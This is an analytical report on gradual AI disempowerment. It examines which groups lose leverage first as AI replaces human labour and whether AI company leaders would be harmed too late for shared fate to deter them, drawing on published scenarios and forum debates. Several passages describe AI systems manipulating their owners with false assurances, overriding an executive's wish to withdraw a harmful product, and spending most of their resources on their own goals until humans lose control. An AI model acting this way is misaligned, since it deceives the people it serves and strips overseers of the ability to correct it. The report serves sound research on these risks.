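# Who Loses Power First in Gradual AI Disempowerment, and Whether Developers Are Affected Too Late to Be Deterred

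## What are gradual disempowerment and the shared-fate argument?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people, without anyone seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out the idea under that name. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe described something abrupt, such as a system that deceives its makers and then seizes control, or a person who uses AI to build a weapon. In the gradual version, companies, officials and ordinary users hand over work and decisions because machines handle them better or more cheaply, until people have little say in how the world runs.

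According to the shared-fate argument, the people who build AI will avoid catastrophe because they would suffer it along with everyone else. The shared-fate deterrent is the restraint this risk is supposed to produce. If the argument is right, AI companies need less outside pressure than a chemical plant whose owners live upstream and avoid its pollution.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to reconcile with the shared-fate argument. If people lose influence in stages, a clerk or a voter may lose theirs years before the founder of an AI company does, and in the meantime the founder may sell shares or leave. The main question is whether the prospect of losing influence that late would still deter developers.

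### Why institutions have served people

Markets and governments mostly give people what they want, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees this. They see two reasons why these institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing one product over another. Institutions have also needed people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large society without it.

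Work and spending are the clearest example. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Workers earn money and spend it, and firms compete for that spending. If AI does the same work for less, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, workers also matter less as customers. Strikes then no longer threaten anyone, and workers have lost leverage, which in this report means the influence a group has because others need something it can withhold.

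Taxation similarly gives a government that depends on its citizens' earnings a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and tolerate their demands. That reason is much weaker if the government lives on taxes from AI profits. The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, whose government gets its income from a source such as oil rather than from its people. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens there engage less in politics, while rulers use the revenue to keep the loyalty of social elites and the army. Even in this example, the loss is uneven, because rulers no longer need most people but keep paying the few they still need.

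Rulers also need people to use force on their behalf. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and a ruler who badly mistreats the population they come from risks a coup. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both checks and make it easier to stop a protest before it grew. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, summarized the thesis in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

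People might foresee their loss of influence and still fail to stop it. A firm that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that does not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Losing influence in one domain also speeds its loss in others, for instance when companies spend their growing wealth on lobbying.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what the people directing it intend. Every system could follow its instructions faithfully while society needed people less each year. This matters for the shared-fate argument because a developer who fears only misalignment, and believes their company has solved it, may conclude that the danger has passed.

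The case for gradual disempowerment rests on a mechanism and some historical parallels, since there is no record of societies that could do without human labour. Duvenaud's personal estimate of the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 is high, at 70–80%. Duvenaud also told Wiblin that there is no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep collecting some small share of a machine economy's output forever. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume that AI progress continues without interruption. The objection is fair, and it makes the thesis conditional on that progress. But an interruption would not necessarily undo the losses. If a war or a financial crash halted AI development after most workers had lost their leverage but before company leaders had lost theirs, the uneven distribution could remain.

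### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. For example, wages in a country might fall to almost nothing as a share of national income while dividends and a generous basic income keep households comfortable. Output grows quickly, but a growing share of it goes into vast computing infrastructure that does work no person asked for or understands, and households have no practical way to redirect it. The country is thriving by the usual measures, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that this prosperity could mask people's loss of influence.

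In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, even though the economy is enormously productive. One way this could happen is through competition for scarce resources such as land and energy. If AI-run businesses can use these more profitably than people can, they will outbid people for them, and the cost of food and housing may rise faster than human incomes, even though entertainment might be nearly free.

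In the Wiblin interview, Duvenaud places these two conditions in sequence. First, possibly for a long time, services get cheaper and better, and people enjoy what Duvenaud calls their luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The "scary phase" comes once that economy has doubled enough times for land, power or some other basic resource to run short. Duvenaud adds in passing that people might lose the contest for political power faster than this.

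If people lose political power first, they lose the means of objecting while they are still comfortable. By the time they have a material reason to object, objecting no longer helps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Both losses can happen while the population remains large and prosperous, so the point of no return, when the means of restoring influence disappear, need not feel like a disaster.

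### The shared-fate argument in its defenders' terms

A clear statement of the shared-fate argument appears in a May 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on AI risk. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, had described AI development as a coordination problem in which everyone might privately think the race is madness, but nobody wants to be the one urging caution while others surge ahead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people across essentially all fields.)

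Matthew Barnett disagreed in the comments on Sharpe's essay. Barnett co-founded the AI company Mechanize and acknowledges standing to profit from it, but says these views came before the company. Barnett argues that extinction risk is "highly non-rival": an unsafe system that destroys the world kills the engineers and investors who built it, so they cannot push the harm onto outsiders the way a factory dumps waste into a river. Barnett adds that the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, also reach far beyond the company that gets there first, and that AI companies hold billions of dollars in equity that a catastrophe would wipe out. Barnett concludes that "each lab's private calculus already contains a big slice of the social calculus."

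A stripped-down version of this reasoning fits into two lines of algebra. Suppose that faster development brings the world an extra benefit $b$ and adds a probability $p$ of a catastrophe that would cost the world $L$. Going faster is worth it for society if

$$b > pL.$$

A developer who receives a fraction $s$ of the benefit and bears the same fraction $s$ of the loss benefits from going faster if $sb > spL$. The $s$ cancels, so going faster is in the developer's interest exactly when it is in the public interest. Barnett's "big slice" claim has the same structure but is weaker than this exact match.

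Barnett explains the companies' apparent race using a model by the economist Charles Jones. In the model, a planner weighs a permanent gain in consumption growth against a one-time risk of extinction, and stops when the extra risk is no longer worth the extra growth. People who put different numbers into such a model will choose different speeds. Barnett thinks the companies estimate the risk as lower, or value the growth more highly, than their critics do. In his view, the companies and their critics disagree about facts and forecasts, and no company is cheating the rest of the world.

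People who want AI development to stop accept part of this argument. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the same puzzle of why the builders would build AI if everyone dies and they "die too". One cynical answer it considers is that they expect someone else to build it anyway and might as well get rich first. Carl Shulman, replying to Barnett in the forum thread, objected that a company in a race counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors already impose. The game-theoretic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result. Shulman's objection does not dispute Barnett's assumption that the catastrophe would reach everybody when it comes.

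### The premise about timing

The inequality above doesn't account for when the harm occurs. This hardly matters for a sudden catastrophe, because there is no period in which outsiders are ruined while developers are doing well. The shared-fate argument works only if the harm reaches everyone at about the same time, though it doesn't have to be soon.

Gradual scenarios put in doubt the premise that developers would share the harm they cause. In Barnett's comparison, a factory can pollute a river and leave others to bear the harm, but developers could not shift extinction onto others in this way. In a gradual scenario, however, outsiders can lose their livelihoods or their political influence years before the people responsible are affected. The point about equity may even reverse, because in relative disempowerment the economy booms and income moves from wages to the owners of capital, so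 shares in AI companies could gain value as the process advances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, says that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The harms of gradual disempowerment would have all three features.

In fairness to Barnett, the comment was about extinction, and Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could plausibly end there too. In that case developers would die along with everyone else. But they might not share in the loss of power during the long period before extinction, when most of the decisions get made.

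In this report, leaders are the founders, chief executives and directors who decide what an AI company does, and staff are its other employees. Insiders are leaders, staff and early investors. Exit is any step by which an insider escapes part of a later harm, such as selling shares, resigning or moving away. The intervention window is the period in which people outside the companies can still change the outcome. Four dates describe any gradual scenario.

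| Date | Symbol | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Others' harm | $t_O$ | People outside the companies first suffer serious losses of income, security or political influence |
| Exit | $t_E$ | Insiders can first escape a substantial part of the later cost |
| Window closes | $t_W$ | Outsiders can no longer change the outcome (the point of no return) |
| Leaders' harm | $t_L$ | Leaders suffer serious losses of their own that they cannot escape |

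The following sections examine the order of these dates. The shared-fate argument assumes that $t_O$ and $t_L$ nearly coincide and that exit is worthless, since nobody can escape extinction by selling their stake. The order most damaging to the deterrent is $t_O < t_E < t_W < t_L$. In that case, outsiders are harmed first, then insiders cash out, then the window closes, and leaders are harmed last. If leaders were harmed before the window closed, their losses could make them allies of the public while an alliance was still useful. Leaders may also foresee a late harm and act early, so a late $t_L$ weakens the deterrent without necessarily eliminating it.

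The dates are less precise than the symbols suggest. Different outsiders reach $t_O$ at different times, and a society could pass $t_W$ without anyone noticing. Staff can exit only if they own something they can sell or have somewhere else to go, so $t_E$ may differ a good deal between an early investor and a new hire. The date of leaders' harm, $t_L$, depends heavily on whether harm includes losing influence, since a chief executive might keep a fortune but no longer control the company. That date may also never arrive. If AI systems go on doing what a few company leaders tell them, the result is power concentration, in which a few people keep or gain control while most lose it, and those leaders would not share the common fate.

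## In what order would groups lose power, and has it begun?

### How leverage sets the order

A group should lose its leverage once AI can cheaply supply what the group could otherwise withhold. Suppose a group's contribution is worth $v$ to whoever depends on it, and replacing that contribution with AI would cost $c$. The most the group can demand for continuing to cooperate is

$$\min(v, c).$$

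When no substitute exists, $c$ is effectively infinite, and the group can bargain for anything up to $v$. Once $c$ drops below $v$, every further improvement in AI lowers the most the group can bargain for, even if it works as well as before. Groups should therefore lose leverage roughly in the order in which AI becomes a cheap substitute for what they provide. The exception is people who control the AI, since they can withhold the substitute.

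Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, imagine a company in 2030 that can buy an AI system to do a junior employee's work for 10,000 dollars a year. They put the saving at 80% or more, so the employee costs at least 50,000 dollars. If the employee's work is worth, say, 80,000 dollars a year to the company ($v$), the employee could have bargained for up to that amount before the AI system was available. Once the company can replace the employee for 10,000 dollars ($c$), that becomes the limit. Laptops raised $v$ by helping analysts get more done, but $c$ didn't change because a laptop couldn't do the analysis alone.

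Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers from the bottom of a company upwards, which they call pyramid replacement. Companies first hire fewer juniors, because this saves money without firing anyone. A recession or a bad quarter then gives them a reason for layoffs. As AI systems take on longer tasks, companies cut middle managers and then senior ones, until only the top executives remain. In a footnote, they call keeping the executives "a natural decision when the decision-makers are the C-suite". Executives might be as replaceable as their managers and still outlast them, because their subordinates can't dismiss them. Drago and Laine think some boards would eventually dismiss the executives too, but they call this the most speculative part of their account.

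Manual workers would probably keep their leverage longer, since Drago and Laine expect capable robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work. Pay may be a poor warning that workers are about to lose leverage. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations, wages rise while AI does some of the economy's tasks and then collapse before it does all of them.

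Rival firms are companies whose products AI developers, or businesses built on their systems, could replace. How they fare depends on what they own. In Drago and Laine's account, a marketing agency sells work that AI can do and a café chain sells to households whose incomes are falling, so both become irrelevant. Landlords and energy companies own things that AI developers need and can't copy, and may earn more than ever. Drago and Laine also expect developers to charge every industry for access to their AI and then enter those industries themselves. Being rich beforehand may not help. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

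Citizens are harder to place in this order. AI can't take over their right to vote, but it can replace the taxes, labour and military service that give a government a reason to respect election results. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that taxation matters much here and puts more weight on people's ability to stop working or rebel. On either view, citizens could keep the vote after losing the means to enforce it. Redistribution might even weaken their position. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government becomes the main distributor of the wealth AI produces, it gains economic leverage over the people who live on its payments.

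There is some evidence that citizens can avoid this. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively strong democracies did not. Norway is the usual example. So the order may depend on both how replaceable citizens are and how much power they have when the new revenue arrives.

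Officials and soldiers can delay or refuse orders, which is one reason a government might want to replace them with AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems a government can control do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Clerks and soldiers are therefore more exposed than ministers. Drago and Laine guess that politics will be among the least affected careers, since most people want a human in the job and politicians set the rules. But politicians may come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, in which case they would keep their posts but lose much of their influence.

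By the same reasoning, the leaders of AI companies lose leverage last, if they lose it at all, because they control the AI systems that weaken everyone else by replacing them. This assumes that owning an AI system means controlling it. Mowshowitz disputes this, arguing that owners who insist on approving their systems' decisions will lose to owners who let the systems run by themselves.

On this analysis, junior office workers would lose power first, then senior ones and the firms that sell office work, then manual workers. Citizens in general and lower-level officials would come next, followed by politicians, owners of scarce resources and AI company leaders. This order is rough, because some of the losses would overlap and one person can belong to several groups. For example, a software engineer might lose their job, keep their vote and grow richer from shares in the same year.

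### Five scenarios compared

Several researchers have written fairly detailed scenarios, which provide a weak check on the predicted order. The check is weak because the writers knew each other's work. Kulveit and colleagues discuss earlier writing by three of the others, and Drago and Laine thank Duvenaud for reviewing a draft.

The oldest of the five is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes AI that becomes very good at pursuing measurable goals, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes, but is much less help in working out what people want. For a while everyone gets richer. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. The public senses that something is wrong and pushes for reforms that mostly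 fail to address it, while countries that slow AI down fall behind. Later, leaders discover that they hold authority only on paper. Christiano's example is a military commander who gives an order and finds that nothing happens.

It is hard to say who loses first in Christiano's account, because early on people lose the ability to tell whether they still have influence. An investor with manipulative advisers, for example, might never notice that their influence was gone. This complicates the reasoning from leverage, which depends on a group knowing what it can withhold and noticing when a threat stops working.

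Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web". In the first version of the story, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin trading mainly with each other and eventually need nothing from other companies. One of them develops software that can also do engineering. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with "very generous retirement packages". Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing. Board members remain, but they are "concerned and overwhelmed" and can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone is certain that something is wrong, the firms are too well defended and too necessary to stop. They then use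 up resources that humans need to survive.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever firm automates next, so it matters little which job goes first. This is a good reason not to read too much into any precise order. In the first two versions, though, workers lose their jobs before board members lose control, so the order changes mainly within the workforce.

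In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which happen in one blow, with slower "accumulative" ones, in which separate, smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. The paper's illustrative scenario is set in 2040, when AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The promised new jobs haven't appeared in large numbers, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships.

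| Scenario | Who loses first | What becomes of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2019) | No clear group; people lose the ability to judge whether they still have influence | Investors grow richer but advisers manipulate them; leaders later find they have no real control |
| Critch (2021) | Managers or engineers, depending on the version, and firms that automate slowly | Board members lose their grip while their companies prosper, and die with everyone else |
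| Kasirzadeh (2024) | Workers, alongside people harmed by manipulation, crime and surveillance | They probably gain at first, since benefits go to those with the resources to adapt; a final collapse would reach them too |
| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | Workers, then citizens whose taxes and service governments no longer need | Their companies gain political influence, but power may eventually pass from owners to AI systems |
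| Drago and Laine (2025) | Entry-level office workers | They collect rent from the whole economy and may pass their advantage to their children |

The entries for developers in Kasirzadeh's scenario are partly an inference, since it is about societies, not companies. Still, developers do not lose power first in any of the five scenarios, but these disagree about what happens to them later. Drago and Laine think people who hold a lot of capital when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage, although they treat extinction as the worst case. They imagine someone in the future explaining a family's status by saying that an uncle worked at OpenAI. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, say the debate has focused on AI concentrating power among a few people and neglected the possibility that AI systems end up with it.

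Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't fully support either side of the argument about shared fate. The final collapse is sudden and would presumably hit developers too, as Barnett's version of the argument requires. But it happens only because of years of earlier damage, much of which developers could avoid or even profit from. Their strongest personal reason for caution would be the final collapse, but the decisions that mattered would have come much earlier.

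### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička published *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual scenarios, in August 2026. Besides the objection about uninterrupted progress, it makes the broader complaint that these scenarios treat people as onlookers. Jedlička concentrates on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues, and says that all their feedback loops make the danger worse. Neither account includes feedback in the other direction, in which people see what is happening, organise and change the course of events.

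Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. A recent example is the 2023 Writers Guild of America strike, in which writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects a similar split over AI between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry and who would defend it, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy and would oppose it. People might also act before the technology arrives, much as depositors can ruin a healthy bank by expecting it to fail. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a break in social life that people cause because they expect a break in technology.

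These scenarios do include resistance, so the charge that they leave it out is too strong. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. A diagram in the same paper shows temporary recoveries before the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and they propose taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and faster democratic processes. Outside the two accounts that Jedlička examines, Christiano describes populist reform movements, and in one of Critch's versions people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments can't do so without a civil war. Resistance fails in all these scenarios, and the critique would be more reasonable if it targeted that failure, because the writers mostly assert it without showing why it would happen every time.

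Resistance is probably most likely to work while people still have leverage. The film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 could stop production because studios still needed them. A company would lose nothing if workers it had already replaced went on strike. Jedlička's mechanism therefore matters most if people act in anticipation, while they still have something to withhold. There are signs of this, such as the prominence of AI as an issue in the November 2026 US midterm elections. The historical examples are less encouraging, because Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Jedlička also accepts that authorities could suppress an uprising and come out of it stronger.

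Jedlička is probably right that the course of events will differ between countries. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, which may soften the loss of jobs, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this point, worrying that countries which limit AI to protect human influence will fall behind economically, leaving the strongest economies in places where people have the least say.

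The critique makes the gradual scenarios less certain but doesn't change the order in which groups lose power. Workers and citizens still lose first if they fight back and fail. The critique does suggest another way developers could suffer early. Jedlička mentions that a revolutionary turn could target AI companies and researchers as the people responsible. If that happened before the window closed, leaders would have a personal reason for caution even if AI never escaped their control. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely this is and says the critique is not a complete predictive model.

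### Lost income and lost influence

Most of the evidence is about jobs and pay, which are only indirectly related to influence. Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how weak that link can be. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries. Both earned slightly over 8,000 dollars per person from natural resources in 1995–2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they believe their own survival depends on it.

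Omanis became much better off without gaining the power to remove their ruler. Workers in an AI economy could likewise receive generous payments but have very little say, or lose income for a few years but keep their political rights. Wage and job figures can therefore show who is losing income or work to AI early on, but they can't show on their own that gradual disempowerment has begun.

### What has happened to workers

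The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. The study found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But among workers aged 22–25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

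The 19% gap is relative to less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these jobs have disappeared. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed ones would be about 11% below its starting point ($1.10 \times 0.81 \approx 0.89$). If the less exposed occupations had grown by 25%, the exposed ones would have roughly as many young workers as at the start.

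This matches the first stage of pyramid replacement, which Drago and Laine described in April 2025, a few months before the first version of the payroll study appeared. The details match too. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put the relative decline at 16% and found that companies had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, with little change in pay. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helps people do it. The decline remained when they excluded technology companies and allowed for shocks to individual firms, so a slump in the technology industry can't be the whole explanation. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the 2026 revision, they say the new data strengthen several of the earlier patterns.

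Some of the decline in hiring of young people may have had a cause other than AI, such as rising interest rates. SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT launched only in November of that year. The ADP figures that SIEPR presents also cover a fixed group of firms that used the payroll service for five years. This leaves out new companies, where some young people may have found work.

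These studies measure employment or hiring, so they are mainly evidence about income. They also give some evidence about leverage at work, since a graduate with no job offers has little to bargain with, but almost none about political influence, because an unemployed 24-year-old has the same vote as before. Experienced workers might even gain leverage for a time. If companies stop training juniors, they will have fewer senior people to choose from in ten years, and those people could demand more until AI can do their work as well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related risk, that firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely.

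Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no displacement across the economy as a whole. This suggests that most American workers can still threaten to quit, since they can do so only if another employer would take them. Economy-wide displacement is therefore probably a better guide to workers' leverage than labour's share of national income. If an investment boom raised profits at chip makers and data centre owners, labour's share would fall even if every worker kept the same job at the same wage.

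Barnett, who argued that developers share everyone's fate, guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125 (quoted in Drago and Laine). One of Barnett's reasons is that people need food and AI systems don't, so competition could push wages below subsistence. Another is that capital becomes the scarce input when labour is abundant, so its owners earn more. If this happened, other people would suffer serious harm while the owners of AI companies grew richer, which is the order that most weakens the shared-fate deterrent.

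Some proposed measures would track influence more directly. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to provide as large a share as oil does in these countries, the government would resemble a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how well democratic processes still affect outcomes. These are harder to measure than jobs, so influence could decline for some time before anyone had good data on it.

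### What has happened to rival firms

If leverage sets the order, software companies should be among the first firms to lose it, since they sell something that AI can write. Drago and Laine thought in 2025 that technology companies could be largely automatable after one or two more leaps in AI performance. It is much less clear whether AI developers have begun to displace software companies than what has happened to young workers. A fall in software companies' share prices would show only that investors expect trouble, and a developer's rising revenue might come from new spending. The payroll studies don't settle it either, because they track workers, not customers. Convincing evidence would be customers replacing software subscriptions with an AI developer's product, or with a tool they had built using it. If they moved to another software company that made better use of AI, the first firm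 would lose influence but software firms as a group would not.

Unlike workers, rival firms can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these come from Chinese companies and are only some months behind the strongest public models. A software company that loses access to an American developer's model, or dislikes its price, can switch to one of them and give up a few months of progress. In terms of the formula above, the developer is easy to replace, so it can't demand much. This makes it harder for one AI company to control the rest of the economy, at least for now. The protection could disappear if the Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, or if a few months' lead became enough to win a market. It is also weaker against a developer that keeps its best systems for its own use.

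Open-weight models don't offer workers similar protection. A cheap model that frees a software company from its supplier also makes the company's junior programmers cheaper to replace. Competition between AI developers could therefore keep power spread across many firms while workers lose leverage sooner.

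## Would the leaders of AI companies lose power, and to whom?

The leaders of AI companies come last in the order above because they control the systems that replace everyone else. These leaders could lose power to AI systems, the government, rivals, investors or their own board, or perhaps nobody can take it from them. These cases differ in when leaders are harmed, $t_L$, and in how a leader who feared the loss would behave.

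### Losing power to AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could eventually disempower everyone, including the owners of AI companies. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts much of this argument for ordinary people but not for those at the top. Davidson works at Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI. He describes the post as rough notes from a couple of days' work.

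Davidson argues that if human work loses its value, wages disappear, but the economy's income still goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI systems invest for them. AI systems would gain economic power only if they kept money for themselves, and Davidson doesn't see why competition would favour that. A firm whose unsupervised AI systems earn as much as possible for a human owner should do as well as one whose AI systems keep the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between cheap copies might push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50%.

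A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Davidson thinks a group this small could agree to restrain competition if it threatened to disempower all of them. Its members deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an agreement. They would also know what was coming, because developers who had solved alignment could give them truthful, superhumanly capable advisers. In the worst case, leaders could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed on their behalf, then come out and control whatever those systems had won.

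Davidson concludes that power concentration is the likely result if there is no misalignment. Davidson thinks scenarios in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved alignment are about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Jan Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. He agrees with Davidson if an aligned system is one that carries out humanity's considered wishes. But if it only does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen, because AI systems inside an institution would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. A government's AI systems might serve the state as a whole, in which case officials would end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems served the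 president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

The same could happen in a company. If a chief executive wanted to withdraw a profitable product because it was harming the public, the company's AI systems might treat this as an error and keep giving good reasons to keep the product. Davidson answers that people in charge would anticipate this and change the systems' goals. That seems right for a founder with firm control of the company, but less so for a hired executive who has to justify each decision to a board.

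Kulveit draws a comparison with the British monarch, who no longer controls the taxes that officials still collect in the monarch's name. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose power in a smooth, unnoticed process. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded after defying their parliaments, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave up their remaining powers partly to avoid the same end. On that reading, the comparison fits a violent AI takeover better than a gradual one. The commenter acknowledged that persuasion played some part, since aristocrats read commoners such as Voltaire and sometimes came to agree with them.

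Another of the paper's authors described how leaders could lose power without being deceived. A leader might accept the bargain "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which the leader's AI takes over and is free to do anything. Each leader who accepts gains a short-term advantage, which pushes the others to accept too. The same author added that even leaders who want to cooperate may fail, because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains.

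This reply answers Davidson better than the one about kings does. Truthful advisers and a small group help leaders who want to avoid losing power, but the hundred-year bargain appeals to people who understand that they would eventually lose control and don't mind. However, the reply offers little support for the shared-fate argument, because the prospect of losing control in a century doesn't deter a leader who would knowingly accept that trade.

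### Does owning capital preserve influence?

Much of this dispute depends on whether people who own wealth keep their influence over how the world runs. Kulveit gave several reasons to doubt that they will. Ordinary investors may not manage to own a share of everything while the economy is changing radically, because the firms that become important may not be the ones they hold. Property rights and redistribution depend on a state to enforce them. Income can also arrive in someone's name without giving them any say in how it is earned or spent.

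Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that losing property would be more dangerous if nobody could earn a wage. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but without wages everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if they lose their pension.

The commenter also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic's plan to list its shares weakens that example, but the best opportunities may still go to insiders first. Another reader responded that rules on who can invest restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would therefore concentrate wealth among the humans who are allowed to invest, which supports Davidson's conclusion.

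Davidson and a critic had a similar exchange about whether AI systems could accumulate wealth. The critic said that Davidson's reasoning about wages would also imply that companies can never grow, since competition should push their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and build a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI systems' wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, but expected them to come close.

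Even a small leak could matter over a long enough period. Suppose AI systems direct 1% of the world's wealth towards ends that no human chose, and that this part grows faster than the rest by $g$ a year. The two parts are equal after

$$t = \frac{\ln(99)}{g}.$$

This takes about 46 years if the gap in growth is 10 percentage points, and about 230 years if it is 2 points. The rich lose the same proportion as everybody else in this calculation, but they start with far more, so they would still be influential long after a household with modest savings had lost its influence. A leak of this kind therefore makes $t_L$ very late.

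In culture, Davidson expects people with money to determine which films, arguments and ideologies succeed, even if AI systems produce nearly all of them. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what people want. Kulveit thinks, for example, that anonymous X accounts run by people in India and Pakistan have influenced Elon Musk's views, though those people have almost no money by comparison. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems producing culture, and that ideas which badly harmed their believers would make those believers lose influence. The second point assumes that the harm is visible, but an idea that made a wealthy person slightly more willing to delegate each year might do no visible harm for decades.

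Capital alone looks like a weak guarantee of continued influence. Someone who only holds shares depends on a government to honour the claim and has no leverage if it doesn't, whereas a founder who controls the AI systems a government relies on could withhold them. Leaders of AI companies would keep their influence mainly through that control, and many ordinary investors could lose theirs while still receiving dividends.

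### How competition could disempower leaders too

Davidson also tried to construct the most convincing version of the opposing view, and found it more persuasive than expected. The scenario begins with about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular markets. Developers have made systems that don't seek power but are still somewhat misaligned. People use these systems because they bring a competitive advantage, and justify it by coming to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, or that nobody needs to care what happens in 20 years. Users prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop studying the losses because the findings make them look bad.

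A minority keeps investing cautiously, but it starts fewer companies and its share of wealth shrinks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that spend over 99% of what they control on their own goals.

Leaders fail to stop this for several reasons. There are now hundreds of them, counting senior staff and officials. They aren't going to die, so their selfish reason to act is weak. Some refuse to deal with rivals they consider wicked. They also can't verify each other's promises, because one country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to confirm that it will keep a promise, and the second country won't allow an inspection by an AI that is itself unverified.

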